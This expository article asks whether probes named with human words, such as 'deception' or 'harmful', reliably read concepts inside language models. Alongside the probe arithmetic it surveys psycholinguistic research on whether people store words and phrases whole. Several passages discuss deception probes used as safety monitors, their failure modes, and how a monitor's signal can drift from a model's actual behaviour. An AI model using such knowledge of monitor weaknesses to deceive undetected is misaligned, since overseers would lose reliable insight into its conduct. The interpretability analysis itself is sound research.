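# Whether language models hold word-like concepts that probes named with human words can reliably read

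## What does it mean to read a concept from a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. As the network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers can record. A probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to judge, for example, whether a reply is deceptive or a request is harmful. The words "deceptive" and "harmful" come from the people who labelled the probe's training examples, and the model may not contain anything that corresponds to them.

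### From text to activations

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single letters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often, joins it into a new token and repeats. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with the toy corpus "set new new renew reset renew". Here "n" and "e" merge first, then "ne" and "w". A few merges later the vocabulary also contains "re", an English prefix, although the algorithm uses only pair counts and has no rule about prefixes.

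GPT-4o's vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, enough to give most English words one each, but words and tokens don't always match. "Anyhow" is one token in mid-sentence but two, "Any" and "how", at the start of a sentence, and the Spanish word "hondo" ("deep") is split into "h" and "ondo". The tokenizer normally doesn't merge text across spaces, so "New York" takes at least two tokens no matter how often it occurs.

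The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It computes updates and adds them on, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out:

vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from other positions, so the vector at "bank" can reflect an earlier "river". The feed-forward update transforms each position's vector separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied base models whose activations each contain between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers.

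### A probe worked by hand

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks, named them probes and likened them to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once. Most probes are linear. They compute

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single offset. The product w·x means: multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score (also known as the logit) into a probability, with a score of zero at 50%. To train a probe, a researcher collects, say, 200 deceptive replies and 200 honest ones, records an activation for each, and lets an optimizer adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as they can. The model itself stays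 as it was.

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of four thousand, and training had produced w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1. A new reply gives the activation x = (2, −1, 0.5). Then w·x = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, the score is 2 − 1 = 1, and the probability of "deceptive" is about 73%. Adding (10, −30, 0) moves the activation far away, to (12, −31, 0.5), but the score is still 1 because the added part contributes 15 − 15 + 0 = 0. A linear probe measures only how far an activation extends along one direction, w, so changes perpendicular to w don't affect the score.

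In real activations with 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 400 training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. A probe's accuracy is therefore meaningful only on examples held out of training. Barez and colleagues also describe a control that John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised in 2019, in which researchers train a second probe on random labels and count only how much more accurate the first probe is.

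Safety teams like probes because they require little data and computation. Tsatsos estimates that a probe needs a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input. Probes may also reveal information missing from a model's replies. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that researchers have recovered correct answers from the residual stream for questions on which the model's output was a hallucination. Researchers disagree about how far probes for harm and deception detect those concepts rather than the vocabulary that goes with them. A probe tests only for a concept that someone thought to label, whereas the Jacobian lens (J-lens) lists the vocabulary tokens that an activation disposes the model to produce.

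### Five premises behind the name

A probe's arithmetic is simple, but naming the probe after a human concept makes a strong claim about the model. Going from "this classifier separates my examples" to "this classifier detects deception in the model" requires five premises. A company might, for example, attach a probe named "deception" to its sales assistant.

1. *Existence*: the model has a unit for the concept. The assistant might instead have one mechanism for inflating prices and an unrelated one for hiding defects, with nothing that the two share.
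2. *Coverage*: the unit covers the same cases as the word. The nearest unit might respond to any false sentence, honest mistakes and fiction included, and not to a true sentence chosen to mislead.
3. *Presence*: the unit is active whenever the concept is in use. It might be active when the assistant has to construct a new lie, and inactive when it produces "only two left at this price", a stock phrase that it retrieves whole.
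4. *Stability*: the unit has the same direction in every context. A probe from English conversations might score zero on Turkish ones because the direction there is perpendicular to w.
5. *Linearity*: a linear classifier can find the unit. Let one number in the activation be +1 if the reply affirms a claim and −1 if it denies it, and let another be +1 if the model's stored facts support the claim and −1 if they contradict it. The reply is deceptive when the signs differ. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates those cases from the honest ones, though their product does so at once.

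Even existence doesn't follow from behavior, since a system might deceive without representing deception anywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) retells a counterexample from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: one can sensibly describe a chess computer as thinking that it is good to get the queen out early, even though its program contains no representation with that content.

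When a model doesn't represent a concept linearly, a more powerful probe can sometimes read it. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) found that probes whose scores include products of pairs of quantities beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20 percentage points of AUC on a task about agreement between tokens. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. But a powerful enough classifier can compute the answer itself from scattered cues, so its success is weak evidence that the model had already computed it. Most researchers accept missing some concepts in exchange for a result they can interpret.

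### The linear representation hypothesis

Stability and linearity are together called the linear representation hypothesis. It states that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that how far an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, which applies to every feature a network uses, from a weak version, which applies only to some.

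The strong version is false, because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two openly available language models, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version can't be disproved, because it claims only that some concepts are linear, and finding one that isn't doesn't contradict that. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim can be tested only for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs at a time. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats it as a family of hypotheses. Even very similar relations can differ in whether they are linear. In two models, the link from a country to its capital is linear but the link from a company to its chief executive is not, apparently because countries and their capitals occur together more often in the training text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns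 that directions can also change between layers or languages.

A small model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello shows how the choice of label affects a probe's accuracy. Linear probes reached 99% accuracy for "my piece" and "your piece", but only 62 to 75% for "black" and "white". Either labelling follows from the other, given whose turn it is. But if the model represents pieces as "mine" or "yours", colour is the product of that value and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot compute a product. Deception in the sales example poses a similar problem. Anyone who had tested only "black" and "white" would have concluded wrongly that the model keeps an imprecise record of the game.

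Even if the strong version had been true, it would not have established coverage. It concerns the features a network has, and a network could represent every one of them as a straight line without any of them matching an English word.

### Decodable is not the same as used

If the probe does well on fresh examples, the information can be decoded from the activation. No layer adds information that the input lacked, so a probe measures how convenient the format is for decoding. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture helps a person recognize the lion in time to react. A format can become more convenient even without learning. In a network for recognizing handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

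A probe of a language model needs to be compared with a baseline that sees only the text. *Before the Choice* (2026) treats such baselines as part of what a claim about internal representations means, because a deterministic model's input determines its activations.

Whether the model uses the information is a different matter, one that neuroscientists also face when they decode signals from brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites models that encode linguistic properties for which their task has no need, and evidence that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how much a property matters to behaviour. To find out, one has to intervene. Amnesic probing, a method that Barez and colleagues set out, subtracts from an activation the part that lies along w:

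x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

In the worked example, w·w is 3.5, so (2, −1, 0.5) becomes roughly (1.14, −1.29, 1.07). The product w·x′ is then zero, so the probe returns −1, as it would for any other activation changed in the same way. If the model's output changes, the removed part mattered, provided the removal took out nothing else. An unchanged output is inconclusive, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

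*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap for a probe that reads truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. The researchers broke the activations down into 16,384 candidate features and ranked them twice, by how closely they line up with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting features from both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and deleting the same number of random features flipped 1%. Part of the gap comes from the ranking, which ignored how active each feature was. A selection that took activity into account flipped 17.6%. Still, much of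 what the probe reads makes little difference to the answer, even though the probe's direction as a whole does influence the model.

A model can also use information that probes largely miss. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in a vision model that counts objects. Probes recover little about the count from some middle-layer activations, but swapping those activations changes the model's answer. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

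A monitor can rely on information that a probe decodes from the model, even if the model doesn't use it. But the monitor works only while that information stays correlated with the model's behaviour, and if the model doesn't use the information, nothing in the model's own workings maintains that correlation.

### Words, concepts and the comparison with people

What counts as a word depends on the standard used. "I'm" is one word by spelling but two by grammar. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, and Jurafsky and Martin show a sentence ("Yao Ming reaches the finals") that has three words by one standard and five by another. In English, splitting text at spaces mostly works. A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries meaning or grammar, such as "patrol" and "-ing" in "patrolling". A multiword expression is a sequence of words that behaves in some respect as one unit, such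 as "pick up" or "break a leg".

Philosophers disagree about whether concepts are mental representations, abilities or abstract objects. Cognitive scientists mostly treat them as mental representations, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a concept as a representation that refers to things in the world and that thinkers can recombine in deliberate thought. For neural networks, Barez and colleagues define a concept more loosely, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. A probe named with a human word requires something narrower, a word-like concept, which is an internal unit that the model reuses wherever the word's meaning applies.

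Human language is a useful comparison because it is the best-studied case of a system that both stores expressions and builds them. A child who has never heard the word "wug" can form "wugs" by rule, but has to memorize "went" because no rule produces it. Speakers could either store "I don't know" whole or build it from its parts, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) describes how linguists have debated such cases for decades. The debate has produced methods, as well as two quantities that we can also compute for a model's training text: how frequent an expression is, and how predictable one part of it is from the other. The debate also bears directly on presence, because if speakers retrieve "pick up" as a single unit, the "up" in it may not be the same as the "up" in "up the hill", and a detector for the ordinary "up" could miss it.

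None of this proves anything about models. Houghton and colleagues trained small models on 150 million tokens, a little under half of the roughly 350 million words an average college-aged person has encountered. They caution that even this comparison may mislead, because people encounter language in situations, while a model gets only the text. A model could also show the human pattern for a different reason than people do. For example, its tokenizer may split the Spanish word "hondo" into "h" and "ondo", which children are not taught to do.

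## Do people store whole words or build them from morphemes?

Psycholinguists call a person's stored knowledge of words and expressions the mental lexicon. *An experimental and computational study of an Estonian single-person word naming* (Lõo, Tavast and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to printed dictionaries. In the dictionary picture, a reader who sees "walked" finds the matching entry, which gives its meaning and pronunciation. But "walked" might have its own entry, or the reader might look up "walk" and "-ed" and combine them. Linguists use the term holistic storage when people keep a complex word or phrase in memory as a whole, even though they could build it from its parts. If people store "walked" that way, a detector for "walk" might miss it, just as one for "up" might miss "pick up".

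Much of the evidence comes from the lexical decision task. Participants see a string of letters and press one button if it is a word and another if it isn't, and the experimenter measures how long they take.

### Every word listed, or every word taken apart

Brian Butterworth proposed in 1983 that people store every word whole, even words made of several morphemes. One argument for this is that the parts often don't give the meaning. A "casualty" is not the state of being casual, so the word needs its own entry, and a reader can't tell in advance which other words will be like it. People can also understand complex words they have never met, so on this view they keep rules as a fallback. Storing every form takes more memory, especially in a language like Estonian, where nouns have fourteen cases in both singular and plural and the word for "book" alone would need 28 entries.

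Taft and Forster (1975), in *Lexical storage and retrieval of prefixed words*, argued instead that readers strip the prefix from "rejuvenate" and find the word by looking up its stem, "juvenate". In their experiments, participants took longer to reject the nonword "juvenate" than "pertoire", which is left over from "repertoire" but is not a stem. They also took longer to reject "dejuvenate" than "depertoire", and *Evidence for morphological composition in compound words using MEG* reports that they often mistook nonwords like "dejuvenate" for real words. If the lexicon contained only whole words, none of these strings would have an entry, and "juvenate" should be no harder to reject than "pertoire". Another experiment used words such as "vent", which occurs alone and also as a stem in "prevent". Participants were slower to recognize such words when the stem was more frequent than the free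 word, which suggests that they found the stem's entry first.

Another possible explanation is that the letters "juven" recur in words with related meanings, such as "juvenile", while "pertoire" occurs in only one word. Lõo and colleagues cite work showing that many apparent effects of decomposition coincide with differences in how consistently a string of letters goes with a meaning.

Decomposing words into morphemes saves memory, and its advocates expected it to save time as well. But it should also cause false starts on words such as "relish", which look prefixed but aren't. *Morphological Analysis in Sentence Reading* (1987) sets out this prediction. A reader who strips "re-" finds no entry for "lish" and has to start again, so "relish" should take unusually long to recognize. In 1994, Schreuder and Baayen questioned whether stripping prefixes would help readers at all with the words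 they actually meet in text.

### Why "corner" primes "corn"

Masked priming lets researchers study the first moments of reading. The experimenter flashes a word, the prime, for less than 60 milliseconds behind a visual mask, so participants are mostly unaware of it. They then see a string of letters, the target, and decide whether it is a word. If they respond faster than they do after an unrelated prime, reading the prime had already activated something they use to recognize the target.

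Rastle, Davis and New compared three kinds of word pairs in 2004. "Cleaner" sped up responses to "clean", and "corner" sped up responses to "corn" about as much, even though the two words are unrelated in meaning. "Brothel" did not do the same for "broth". Since "-er" is an English suffix and "-el" is not, readers seem to split off anything that looks like a suffix before they consider meaning. *Sand, Sandpaper, and Sandwiches* reports the same pattern, with "cashew" and "cash" as the pair without a suffix. The effect also occurs with invented words, which readers cannot have stored. In a French experiment described in *The Salience of Complex Words and Their Parts*, the invented word "sportation" sped up responses to "sport" as much as the real word "sportif" did.

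*Early decomposition in visual word recognition* concludes from such results that "brave" primes "bravely" for the same reason that "arch" primes "archer". In both cases, the longer word splits into a plausible ending and a string that matches the prime. At this stage, it makes no difference that "brave" and "bravely" really share a morpheme.

According to *Morphological Processing as We Know It*, a 2012 review by Amenta and Crepaldi, a prime that participants hear, or see for at least 70 milliseconds, helps only if it is related in meaning to the target, or at least helps far more if it is. So any activation of "corn" by "corner" is brief. An instrument that detected "corn" in a reader's head would give a false alarm on "corner" or detect nothing, depending on when one took the reading.

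The masked priming result is open to dispute. In the standard design each condition has its own targets, "corn" after "corner" and "broth" after "brothel", so some uncontrolled difference between "corn" and "broth" could produce the effect. *Discrimination in lexical decision* describes a stricter design in which the same target follows "corner", "cornea" and an unrelated word. "Cornea" also contains "corn", but "-ea" is not a suffix. "Corner" and "cornea" had comparable effects, which counts against an early stage that detects suffixes. The masked priming studies together show that readers quickly pick up familiar strings inside words, but it is less certain that those strings are morphemes.

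### Words and rules

Steven Pinker proposed in 1991 that people memorize irregular forms and use a rule for regular ones. He and Michael Ullman defended this "words and rules" theory in 2002. Alegre and Gordon (1999), in *Frequency Effects and the Representational Status of Regular Inflections*, explain how memory and the rule differ. The rule adds "-ed" to any verb unless memory supplies an irregular form, as "went" blocks "goed". People extend irregular patterns to new verbs only by resemblance. For example, they often give "splang" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling", by analogy with "sing–sang" and "ring–rang". Sounding like many regular verbs does not make people add "-ed" to an invented verb more readily.

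In the strong version of the theory, people store no regular forms, while in the weak version they may store a few. Researchers can test the strong version with word frequency. If people always build "jumped" from "jump", their response speed should depend on how often they meet "jump" in all its forms, not on how often they meet "jumped". Prasada, Pinker and Snyder tested this in 1990 with pairs such as "jump" and "boil", which are about equally frequent, although "jumped" is much more common than "boiled". Participants read the stem and said the past tense, and they were equally fast with both. With irregular verbs, they produced the frequent past tenses faster. Alegre and Gordon object that these participants had just read the stem, so adding "-ed" was the obvious response even if they also had "jumped" in memory.

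Speech errors gave the opposite result. Stemberger and MacWhinney found in 1986 that speakers make fewer inflection errors on frequent words, which Houghton and colleagues cite as evidence that people store even regular forms. A rule that adds "-ed" to every verb in the same way would not explain the difference. But frequent inflected forms tend to have frequent stems, and a stem that is easy to retrieve might reduce errors, so a good test has to hold the stem's frequency constant.

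Alegre and Gordon ran five lexical decision experiments to test whether an inflected word's own frequency affects how quickly people respond to it. In the first, 31 students judged 66 regularly inflected words. The stems had similar combined counts across all their forms, between 99 and 122, while the counts for the inflected words themselves ranged from 0 to 101. Across the five experiments, an inflected word's own frequency affected response times only above about 6 occurrences per million words, whereas simple words showed the effect at every frequency. These results contradict both the strong version of the words-and-rules theory, which predicts no effect for regular forms, and plain full listing, which predicts that rare inflected words will behave like rare simple ones.

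### Two routes in a race

We would expect a threshold if readers tried both methods at once. Baayen, Dijkstra and Schreuder (1997), in *Singulars and Plurals in Dutch*, proposed that a reader searches memory for the whole word while also parsing it into morphemes, and whichever route finishes first determines the response. Suppose parsing always takes 600 milliseconds, while finding the whole form takes 450 for a common word and 700 or 800 for rarer ones. The reader responds to the common word after 450 milliseconds and to all the rarer ones after 600. Frequency therefore affects response time only among words common enough to be found whole before parsing finishes.

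The Dutch experiments used noun plurals in "-en". Participants recognized the plural more slowly than the singular when the singular was more common, but recognized both equally fast when the plural was more common. If readers always split off "-en", doing so should have slowed them by the same amount each time. Baayen and colleagues could fit the reaction times with essentially one free parameter, the speed of the parsing route. Other researchers have found the same pattern in Italian, French and English.

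Parsing was slow for these nouns. The researchers attributed this to a conflict that readers have to resolve when they split "-en" off a noun, because "-en" is mainly a verb ending. In their third experiment, a form's own frequency again had a solid effect for nouns but no effect for verbs. They concluded that readers store many noun plurals to avoid the conflict.

Joan Bybee's network theory gives another reason why nouns and verbs might differ. In that theory, people store whole words and connect those that share sounds and meanings, and morphemes are only patterns in the connections. The more related forms a word has, the more their connections outweigh the word's own frequency. An English noun usually has two forms and a regular verb four, so frequency effects should be weaker for verbs. Later studies found effects of whole-form frequency for Dutch verbs. Neither explanation rules these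 out, but they make the contrast between nouns and verbs less sharp than it looked in 1997.

The frequency of a whole verb form and the frequency of its stem can both affect how accurately people recognize it. In *Decomposability and mental representation of French verbs*, a lexical decision study, participants made errors on 8.24% of verb forms that were frequent as wholes and 11.01% of those that were rare. They made errors on 7.79% of forms with frequent stems and 11.45% of forms with rare stems. The two effects did not interact, and regular verbs did not differ reliably from irregular ones. It is hard to explain both effects if readers use only whole forms or only stems.

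### From a concept to a spoken word

Speaking runs in the other direction, from a meaning to a form. Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer (1999), in *A theory of lexical access in speech production*, divide the process into stages, each of which passes its result to the next. A speaker who wants to mention some dogs goes through them roughly as follows:

1. *Conceptual preparation*: the speaker settles on the concept of a dog, and on there being more than one.
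2. *Lexical selection*: the concept activates the lemma for "dog", which is a representation of the word that carries its grammar but not its sound.
3. *Morphological and phonological encoding*: the speaker retrieves "dog" and the plural "-s" and arranges their sounds into a syllable.
4. *Phonetic encoding and articulation*: the speaker turns the syllable into instructions for the mouth and carries them out.

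Speakers produce two or three words a second and can begin to name a clear picture within 600 milliseconds. According to *Lexical access* (Cutler, 2002), models of word production all treat retrieving a word's meaning and retrieving its sound as separate steps. In the tip-of-the-tongue state, for example, a speaker knows which word they need but cannot find its sound.

In theories of speaking, the lemma is the closest thing to the unit that a word-named probe presupposes, because each word has one and it does not depend on how the word sounds. Alfonso Caramazza and Michele Miozzo argued in 1997 that lemmas do not exist. Part of their evidence was that some people with brain damage make errors of meaning only when they speak, and others only when they write. If a wrongly selected lemma caused these errors, they should appear in both speech and writing. Caramazza and Miozzo also studied speakers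 in tip-of-the-tongue states, who sometimes know a word's grammatical gender and sometimes part of its sound. If speakers could reach the sound only through the lemma, and the lemma supplied the gender, then knowing the sound should depend on knowing the gender, but the two were independent. Caramazza proposed instead that meanings connect directly to spoken and written forms, with no unit for the word in between.

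Levelt's group replied that their theory covers only speech and could be extended to writing in a way that fits the evidence from patients. They also denied that it implies any dependence between gender and sound in tip-of-the-tongue states, because a speaker can select a lemma without being able to report everything attached to it. These replies let the theory keep the lemma but make the lemma harder to test, because fewer observations would now count against it.

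### A lexicon without entries

All the theories so far assume that people store units of some kind, but disagree about their size. The Discriminative Lexicon Model (DLM), a computational model by Harald Baayen and colleagues, drops this assumption. *Letters hide the truth from our eyes* (2026) explains that the DLM stores only connections between forms and meanings, with no entries for either, and computes a meaning afresh each time it receives a form.

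Lõo and colleagues illustrate the model with a lexicon of three words, "cup", "cut" and "cub". It represents a form by its trigrams, the overlapping sequences of three characters, with # for a word boundary, so that "cup" contains #cu, cup and up#. It represents a meaning as a vector, which usually comes from a program that derives vectors from the contexts in which words occur. Learning to understand words means finding a table of weights F that satisfies

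S = C F

where each row of C records which trigrams a word contains and each row of S is a word's meaning. A second table, G, does the reverse for speaking: C = S G. With a large vocabulary the equations hold only approximately.

Suppose one number in the meaning vector represents "container" and is 1 for "cup" and 0 for the other two words. The smallest weights that solve the equation are 0.2 for #cu, 0.4 each for cup and up#, and −0.1 for each of the other four trigrams. "Cup" then gets 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1, and "cut" gets 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. None of these weights is an entry for the word "cup". "Cupboard", which the model was not trained on, gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 because it contains #cu and cup.

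Suffixes emerge in the same way. The weights of trigrams that overlap a suffix come to resemble the average meaning of the words that share it, although the model's input does not mark suffixes. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) links this to an older theory that speakers form new words by analogies such as "servus" is to "servi" as "dominus" is to "domini". The analogy works perfectly only if pluralizing changes every noun's meaning vector in the same way, and it does not. Lõo and colleagues report that in English the change differs between fruits, vehicles and animals. In Estonian, among 65,404 case forms of nouns, it clusters by grammatical case. So even a category as regular as the plural does not correspond to a single direction in these vectors.

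One can object that the researchers reintroduce lexical entries when they train the model, since S has a row for every word and someone has to decide what counts as a word. After training, the rows are no longer necessary. Gary Libben's "flexicon" is a more moderate proposal. Libben rejects the idea of the lexicon as a fixed repository and describes a network that changes with every experience of language, but its units are still symbolic.

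Lõo and colleagues tested the DLM on a single Estonian speaker, who read a large number of words aloud while a camera tracked the speaker's eyes. Measures from the model predicted how long the eyes rested on a word, how soon the speaker began to say it and how long saying it took. Conventional measures such as word frequency predicted the time the eyes rested on a word equally well and the other two somewhat better. Replacing the model's linear mapping with a deep neural network did not reliably improve the predictions. The results show that a model without word entries can predict reading behaviour nearly as well as conventional measures, at least for one reader, but they don't favour giving up entries.

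Homophones may be a better test. English homophones differ in duration, and Lõo and colleagues cite work in which the DLM partly predicts those durations from the words' meanings. A direct connection from meaning to form explains this easily. A theory with strict stages, such as Levelt's, needs some extra mechanism, because "time" and "thyme" share a sound form and each stage passes on only its result, so their difference in meaning should not affect how the speaker articulates them.

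### Telling the positions apart

An effect of a form's own frequency is weaker evidence of storage than it seems, although researchers have treated it as the mark of storage for decades. On the obligatory decomposition account, readers split every word and then recombine the parts, so the effect could arise because they have had more practice recombining frequent pairs. In the DLM, frequent words can be given more weight in training, so the model handles them more accurately without storing any of them. The absence of the effect also proves little, as Ullman, Bulut and Walenski (2024) note in *Hijacking limitations of working memory load to test for composition in language*.

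They therefore tested for composition directly. If people hold "walked" in mind as two pieces and "dug" as one, a series of regular forms should strain working memory more than a series of irregular ones. Forty-six native English speakers saw verbs one at a time and, after each, had to say the verb shown two places earlier. Participants got 64% of regular past tenses right and 72% of irregular ones, although the researchers had matched the two sets for frequency. Regular forms also made it harder to remember the filler words around them. When the same verbs appeared as bare stems, participants got 90% of the regular verbs right and 87% of the irregular ones, so the regular verbs were not harder in themselves.

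The errors are more informative. Participants dropped the ending of regular forms, saying "walk" for "walked", in 6.0% of responses, and made the corresponding error with irregular forms, saying "dig" for "dug", in 0.4%. They substituted another ending, as in "walking", in 5.2% of responses to regular forms and 0.2% of responses to irregular ones. These errors suggest that the ending is separable from the stem. Participants probably did not stop reading at "walk" merely because it is a word in its own right. Ullman and colleagues checked irregular forms that contain the sound of another word, as "told" contains "toll", and found that participants said the shorter word in only 0.72% of responses.

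These results are hard to explain with any theory that treats all past tenses alike, whether as wholes or as combinations. But they don't show that people build every regular form, because the disadvantage disappeared for regular verbs that rhyme with irregular ones, such as "glide" with "ride", and, in women, for frequent regular verbs. *Children's Computation of Complex Linguistic Forms* found a similar sex difference at ages 8 to 12. Both sexes showed signs of storing irregular past tenses, but only girls showed signs of storing regular ones.

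Timing also helps separate the theories, because obligatory decomposition requires people to process a word's parts before the whole. *Neurophysiological evidence for whole form retrieval of complex derived words* reports that brain responses to the German words "Sicherheit" ("safety") and "Sauberkeit" ("cleanliness") resemble the response to a stored whole as early as 135 to 175 milliseconds. This is hard to reconcile with obligatory decomposition, though the result covers only two words.

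Nearly everyone accepts that people must memorize what no rule predicts and must compose forms they have never met. Theories of irregular past tenses all give memory a role, even those that also split such forms into a stem and an ending. Baayen, who proposed the race model, and Ullman, who helped develop the words-and-rules theory, agree that people can store regular forms, especially frequent ones. Theorists still disagree about whether readers first split every word into morphemes, and about whether storing a word requires an entry for it. If one speaker can store a regular form whole while another builds it from morphemes, we can't tell from its spelling whether the unit for its stem was active.

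## Do people store familiar phrases as wholes?

People must store an idiom such as "kick the bucket" in some form, because nobody could work out from "kick" and "bucket" that it means "die". In 1988, the linguists Charles Fillmore, Paul Kay and Mary Catherine O'Connor defined an idiomatic expression as something a speaker could fail to know while knowing everything else in the language. Speakers have many such expressions to learn. *Dancing with Deer* (Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) cites estimates that multiword expressions make up 30 to 50% of an English speaker's vocabulary.

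But many familiar phrases are regular. Anyone who knows the words "we", "have", "to" and "talk" can build "we have to talk" by rule, just as they can build "walked" from "walk". If people store such phrases whole anyway, detectors for single words could fail on some of the most ordinary sentences.

### Idioms and their parts

The simplest theory is that people store an idiom as if it were one long word. In *The access and processing of idiomatic expressions*, Swinney and Cutler (1979) timed how long participants took to decide whether strings of words were acceptable English phrases. Participants accepted idioms faster than matched ordinary phrases. Idioms should have taken longer if participants had worked out the literal meaning first and turned to the idiomatic one only when the literal one failed. The advantage held for different types of idiom, and whether or not each word made the next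 one likely. Swinney and Cutler concluded that people store idioms in the mental lexicon as they store words. However, the task did not require participants to understand the phrases, so they may have accepted idioms quickly just because they looked familiar.

The long-word theory also has trouble explaining how the grammar of idioms can vary. People can say "the beans that Nathan spilled" and still mean that Nathan revealed a secret, but "the bucket that Grandpa kicked" suggests a real bucket. Bonial and colleagues point out that most idioms are flexible to some degree and that speakers know which changes each one allows. Storing an idiom as a fixed string would not give speakers that knowledge.

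*Lexical access during the production of idiomatic phrases* (Sprenger, Levelt and Kempen, 2006) defended a hybrid account, which adds a "superlemma" for each idiom to Levelt's theory of speaking. The superlemma carries the grammar of the whole phrase and links to the lemmas, or grammatical entries, of its ordinary words. To say "kick the bucket", a speaker selects the superlemma, which activates the lemmas for "kick" and "bucket", and the speaker then retrieves their sounds as usual.

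In the first of three experiments, speakers produced idioms or literal phrases after a prime that was one of the phrase's own words. The prime sped up both, but it helped more with idioms. The theory explains this by the idiom's shared entry, its superlemma. A prime such as "bucket" activates its own lemma, then the superlemma, which activates the rest of the phrase. A literal phrase has no superlemma to pass the activation on. In another experiment, speakers switched between completing idioms and naming single words. Preparing an idiom's last word helped them name words related to it in either sound or literal meaning. So a speaker who says "kick the bucket" to mean "die" still activates the meaning of "bucket" to some extent, and a detector for buckets might give a false alarm.

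Some phrases fall between idioms and regular phrases, such as "kick the habit", where only "kick" is figurative. In *What does memory retrieval leave on the table?*, de Souza, Vegner and colleagues (2025) found that people need more processing for these phrases than for either regular phrases like "kick the door" or idioms like "kick the bucket". If people retrieved some phrases whole and built the others from their words, we would expect a phrase in the middle to behave like one group or the other. The extra processing suggests that people do some of both and have to reconcile the results.

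### Evidence from regular phrases

The words-and-rules theory holds that only idioms and other exceptions need their own entries, because grammar can produce everything else. Usage-based theories, which Joan Bybee helped develop, hold that people's knowledge of a language comes from the particular utterances they have heard and produced. On this view, repetition strengthens the memory of a sequence even if a rule could have produced it. Construction grammar, which Bonial and colleagues favour, makes no sharp division between lexicon and grammar. Its basic unit is the construction, a pairing of form and meaning that can be as small as "un-" or as large as a sentence pattern with open slots.

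One argument that people store regular phrases as wholes comes from pronunciation. Bybee and Joanne Scheibman showed in 1999 that speakers shorten "don't" more in frequent phrases such as "I don't know" than in less frequent ones such as "I don't go". Houghton and colleagues argue that this would be hard to explain if speakers retrieved the same "don't" each time. If "I don't know" has its own entry in memory, it can also have its own shortened pronunciation.

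Frequent phrases might be easy only because they contain frequent words. To test this, Arnon and Snider (2010), in *More than words*, used pairs of four-word phrases that differed only in the last word, such as "we have to talk" and "we have to sit". They matched the phrases in each pair for the frequency of the last word and of the two- and three-word sequences, so that only the frequency of the whole phrase differed in a 20-million-word corpus of telephone conversations. Adults recognized the more frequent phrase faster. Bannard and Matthews (2008) had used similar pairs with young children, who were more likely to repeat "a drink of milk" correctly than "a drink of tea".

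Binomials, pairs of words joined by "and", allow a closer comparison, because reversing the order leaves the words and the grammar unchanged. In 2011, Anna Siyanova-Chanturia and colleagues recorded people's eye movements as they read sentences containing "bride and groom" or "groom and bride". Native speakers were sensitive to how frequent the phrase was and whether it came in its usual order.

People also have general preferences about order, such as putting the shorter word first. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, note that people use both these preferences and their experience of each order when they choose between "radio and television" and "television and radio". Emily Morgan and Roger Levy found in 2016 that general preferences predicted which order people favoured for rare or new binomials, while for very frequent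 ones it depended on which order people had met more often. They again linked this trade-off to frequency in 2024.

Sui, Li and Vasilev (2026), in *From Words to Phrases*, looked for a similar shift in ordinary reading. They analysed the eye movements of 14 native English speakers who had read all of Agatha Christie's novel *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, focusing on 679 adjective-noun pairs such as "third party". When a pair was rare, they read it faster if its words were common. When a pair was frequent, the frequency of its words mattered less, and common words sometimes even slowed the readers down, as we would expect if they had recognized the pair as a unit. For 30 Chinese readers of English, the pattern was reversed, and common words helped more in frequent pairs. Sui and colleagues conclude that native readers move towards treating familiar phrases as wholes, while second-language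 readers keep relying on both the phrase and its individual words.

### Prediction without storage

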